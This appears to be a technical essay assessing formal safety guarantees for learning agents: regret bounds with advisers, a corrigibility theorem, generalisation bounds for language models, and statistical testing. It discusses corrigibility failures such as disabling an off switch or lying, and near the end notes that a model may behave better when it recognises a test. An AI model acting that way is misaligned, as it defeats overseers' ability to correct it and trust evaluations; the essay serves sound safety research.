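Most regret bounds assume either that every mistake is reversible or that the agent starts afresh after each episode. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) shows why some such assumption is necessary. In its example, one action earns 1 per step and the other leads to a state that earns 0 forever, and the two versions of the task swap these actions. An agent that doesn't know which version it faces can't find out safely, so no algorithm has low regret in both.

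Kosoy's agent can ask an adviser to act in its place. The theorem assumes a known reward function, finitely many states and actions, and a list of N hypotheses about the environment and the adviser, one of which is true. The adviser must never take an action that destroys long-term value, and in every state it must take a long-term optimal action with probability above ε. This requires fairly little skill. In a bandit, where no action destroys long-term value, an adviser that picks at random qualifies, and the agent can learn to do much better than the adviser.

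The algorithm works as follows:

1. At regular intervals, the agent picks a hypothesis at random, in proportion to its current probability, and follows the best policy for it.
2. Before each action, it checks that the adviser might take that action under every hypothesis still on the list. If not, it lets the adviser act.
3. It updates the probabilities and drops any hypothesis that has become too unlikely.

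As long as the true hypothesis is on the list, every action the agent takes by itself is one the adviser might have taken, and is therefore safe. The agent can enter a trap only after dropping the true hypothesis, and the bound accounts for that risk.

With rewards between 0 and 1, the discounted average loss per step is at most

c × [N⁶ ln N × (1/ε + A) × (t + 1) × (1 − γ)]^¼,

where A is the number of actions, t is roughly the cost of a non-fatal mistake and c is an unspecified constant. An agent with discount factor γ looks about 1/(1 − γ) steps ahead. Take c = 1, ten hypotheses, four actions, ε = 0.1 and t = 1. For an agent that looks a million steps ahead, the bound is 2.8, which is no help because the loss can't exceed 1. Getting it down to 0.1 requires looking about 640 billion steps ahead. At that horizon, the companion bound says that with 80 per cent probability the agent calls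 on the adviser fewer than four million times, which is very little help for so long a run.

Kosoy's guarantee still improves on convergence alone, because it compares the agent with the best policy starting at the first step. If that policy earns 1 per step, an agent that immediately falls into a trap that earns nothing has a loss of 1, so a bound of 0.1 on the expected loss limits the chance of this to 10 per cent. A guarantee of optimality in the limit would hold even if the agent were certain to fall into the trap.

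A finite list of states is unrealistic for most agents. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, show that in general an agent must either keep asking for help or almost certainly cause a catastrophe. The agent can do better if the adviser's policy belongs to a class that the agent could learn if no mistakes were fatal. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, extend this to agents that must also earn reward in an infinite state space. Their agent asks for help when its current state is too far from any state in which the adviser has already approved the action it is considering. This rule assumes that an action safe in one state is probably safe in similar ones.

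Their bound on catastrophes has the form needed for a safety claim because it covers the agent's total extra risk relative to the adviser over the whole run, and this total shrinks towards zero as the planned run gets longer. But the rate depends on n, the number of dimensions needed to describe a state. The table gives the main factors in the bounds for a million steps, without constants and logarithms.

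| Dimensions (n) | Requests for help | Total extra risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32,000 | 0.03 |
| 10 | 530,000 | 0.53 |
| 100 | 930,000 | 0.93 |

A camera image has thousands of dimensions, so the agent would have to ask about nearly every step unless it could use a much more compact description of its situation.

### How much error a corrigibility proof tolerates

An agent is *corrigible* if it lets people correct it and shut it down. Safe interruptibility covers part of this, but only in the limit. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025; AAAI 2026) bounds the probability of failure for an agent with imperfectly learned goals and imperfect planning.

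The agent maximises a weighted sum of five utilities. In order of decreasing weight, they reward waiting for human approval, keeping the off switch working, telling the truth, avoiding side effects and doing the task. In the one-step version, the agent fails if it acts without approval, switches itself off, lies or causes an avoidable side effect. The theorem is

Pr(failure) ≤ (1/Δ₁ + 1/Δ₂ + 1/Δ₃) × (ε_ctrl + 4ε_model).

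Each Δ is a safety margin, the least utility the agent loses from a certain type of failure. The margins depend on the weights. The planning error ε_ctrl is how far the agent's expected utility falls below the best possible, and ε_model is the largest error in the learned utility.

Suppose the weights are 10, 6, 5, 4 and 1, the task utility lies between −1 and 1, and every avoidable side effect scores −1. The margins are then 4, 4 and 2, so the first bracket equals 1. Even with perfect planning, the bound guarantees nothing once ε_model reaches 0.25. The total utility can range from −26 to 16, so an error of 0.25 is only 0.6 per cent of the range. To guarantee a failure rate of at most 0.1 per cent, the error would have to be below 0.00025, or about six millionths of the range. Multiplying all the weights by ten would widen the margins, but it would also multiply any errors in the five learned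 utilities.

The type of error matters even more than its size. Nayebi's abstract describes the learning error as a mean squared error, which developers can estimate from samples, but the theorem requires a bound on the error for every possible history. A learned measure of truthfulness could be accurate on average and still be badly wrong on the unusual inputs where an agent has most to gain from lying.

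Over T rounds, the bound becomes

Pr(failure) ≤ C_Δ × [ε_ctrl + 4ε_model/(1 − γ)] × (1 + 1/γ + … + 1/γᵀ⁻¹),

where C_Δ again depends on the margins. The bound is proportional to the error but grows exponentially with the number of rounds. It also requires every margin to exceed 2Bγ/(1 − γ), where B is the sum of the weights (with the task's weight multiplied by its largest utility). Nayebi says that suitable weights exist for γ below 1/3, but the condition is stricter than that. The margin for side effects is smaller than the weight on side effects, while B is more than four times that weight. Both can hold only if 8γ/(1 − γ) is below 1, which means γ below 1/9.

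An agent with such a low γ hardly plans ahead. After ten rounds, the last factor in the bound is over 430 million, so if C_Δ is 1, the combined error would have to be below about two billionths for the bound to be informative. For larger γ, Nayebi suggests clipping the rewards, but clipping every round's reward would also shrink the margins, so it isn't clear how this would help.

The multi-step theorem also covers a gradual loss of human control, measured on a scale from 0 to 1. If none of the listed failures occurs, the probability that this measure gets close to 1 within T rounds is at most about exp(−1/(2T)), which is 95 per cent for ten rounds. The theorem is therefore more useful for identifying which quantities matter than for providing a figure for a safety case.

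### Bounds for large language models

Generalisation bounds limit how much worse a trained model can do on new prompts than on the prompts it was trained on. Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, calculated the first informative ones for billion-parameter language models trained in this way. With probability at least 1 − δ, a model's expected score on new prompts is at least its measured score minus

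(1 + 1/√n) × √[(C ln 2 + 2 ln C + ln(2/δ)) / 2m],

where m is the number of training prompts, n is the number of responses to each, and C is the number of bits needed to describe how training changed the weights. The scores run from 0 to 1. The bound doesn't depend on how the developers trained the model, so training need not have converged to anything.

The difficulty is the size of C. With 10,000 prompts, 100 responses to each and δ = 0.05, changing a million 16-bit numbers gives a penalty of 26, which makes the bound useless. If 100 bits describe the whole change, the penalty is 0.07. Zhu and colleagues therefore trained ordinary models first, then trained second models to imitate them while adjusting very few numbers (the technique they used can adjust as few as one). The second models kept 84 to 97 per cent of the performance of ordinary fine-tuning, and the bounds were within 6 to 11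 per cent of the second models' measured accuracy in mathematics, programming, general knowledge and database queries.

A bound can be informative for a large neural network today, but only about its average accuracy, and only if the developers compress the training severely. The prompts must also come from the same source as the training prompts, and the bound doesn't cover tools or environments that change after training. A margin of several percentage points is fine for judging exam scores but too wide to establish that a model causes harm less than once in 1,000 uses.

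Bounds for RLHF need assumptions that are further from practice. *Towards a Theoretical Understanding to the Generalization of RLHF* (Li, Yi and colleagues, 2026) proves that after T updates on n prompts, stochastic gradient ascent falls short of the optimum by at most order T^(−1/8) + n^(−1/2), ignoring logarithms. Making the first term ten times smaller takes 100 million times as many updates. The proof assumes that the learner sees the true reward and that this reward is a weighted sum of fixed features. It also assumes that the feature lists of all possible responses to a prompt are linearly independent, so there can't be more responses than features. A model with 4,096 features could then choose among at most 4,096 responses, which is fewer than the number of tokens in a typical vocabulary.

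Tang and colleagues, whose result on clipped penalties came up earlier, allow the reward model to be wrong. Their bound has one term for limited sampling, one for clipping, and one for errors in the reward model. The last term is the reward model's typical error on its training data, multiplied by a factor that grows as the policy moves away from those data. If the trained policy always gives a response that had a probability of one in 10,000 in the data, the factor is 100. A typical error of 0.1 then makes the term 10, even though the reward never exceeds 1. Developers also usually can't measure the typical error, because they have only people's comparisons, not the true rewards.

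### Testing the finished model

Testing the model after training avoids most of these assumptions. The tests measure the policy the developers have, so it doesn't matter whether training reached an optimum, or which one. They need new prompts, drawn at random from the kind the model will face, and a reliable way to recognise a failure. Zhu and colleagues point out that the penalty for C disappears if the test data played no part in choosing the model. With 10,000 prompts, the measured average score is then within 0.014 of the true one with 95 per cent confidence, whatever the size of the network.

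It is better to count rare failures. A model with failure rate p passes all n independent tests with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. If that probability is below 5 per cent, passing them all rules out p at the 95 per cent confidence level.

| Failure rate to rule out | Clean tests needed | Failures at that rate in a million uses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 10,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 1,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 100 |
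| 1 in a million | 3 million | 1 |

So 299 tests without a failure support a limit of 10,000 failures in a million uses, the same number that the regret bound allows. But the regret bound also covers the learning period, which tests of the finished model can't. In the KL-penalty example, measuring the gap in the objective took about 1.5 million responses, while checking 299 for harm would have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one harmful response.

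A test must be large enough to detect the failure rate that matters. Nayebi proves that no program can decide, for every possible agent, whether it will ever misbehave, but that sampling can check a limited number of steps. The proof's test passes an agent if its estimated failure rate is below 25 per cent, so an agent that misbehaved in one run out of ten would usually pass.

Developers can also easily overstate how many independent tests they have run. Using the same prompts to choose among 100 versions of a model raises the number of clean tests needed for the second row from about 3,000 to 7,600. Asking for 100 responses to each of 30 prompts isn't equivalent to 3,000 independent tests, because the model may fail on a type of prompt that the 30 don't include. Tang and colleagues calculate how to divide a fixed budget between prompts and responses. One response per prompt is best if only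 generating responses uses the budget, and four are best if processing a new prompt uses eight times as much of it as generating a response.

Developers should test agents on whole runs, because small risks add up. If each action independently has a one in 1,000 chance of failure, a run of 1,000 actions has a 63 per cent chance of at least one failure. Developers also have to repeat the tests after any further training.

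The main weakness of testing is that confidence intervals don't account for new kinds of prompts in real use, or for a model that behaves better when it recognises a test. Testing is also impractical for extremely rare harms, because ruling out a failure rate of one in a billion would take three billion tests without a failure. If the harm is irreversible, developers would have to run those tests in a simulation realistic enough for the model to behave as it would in the real world.
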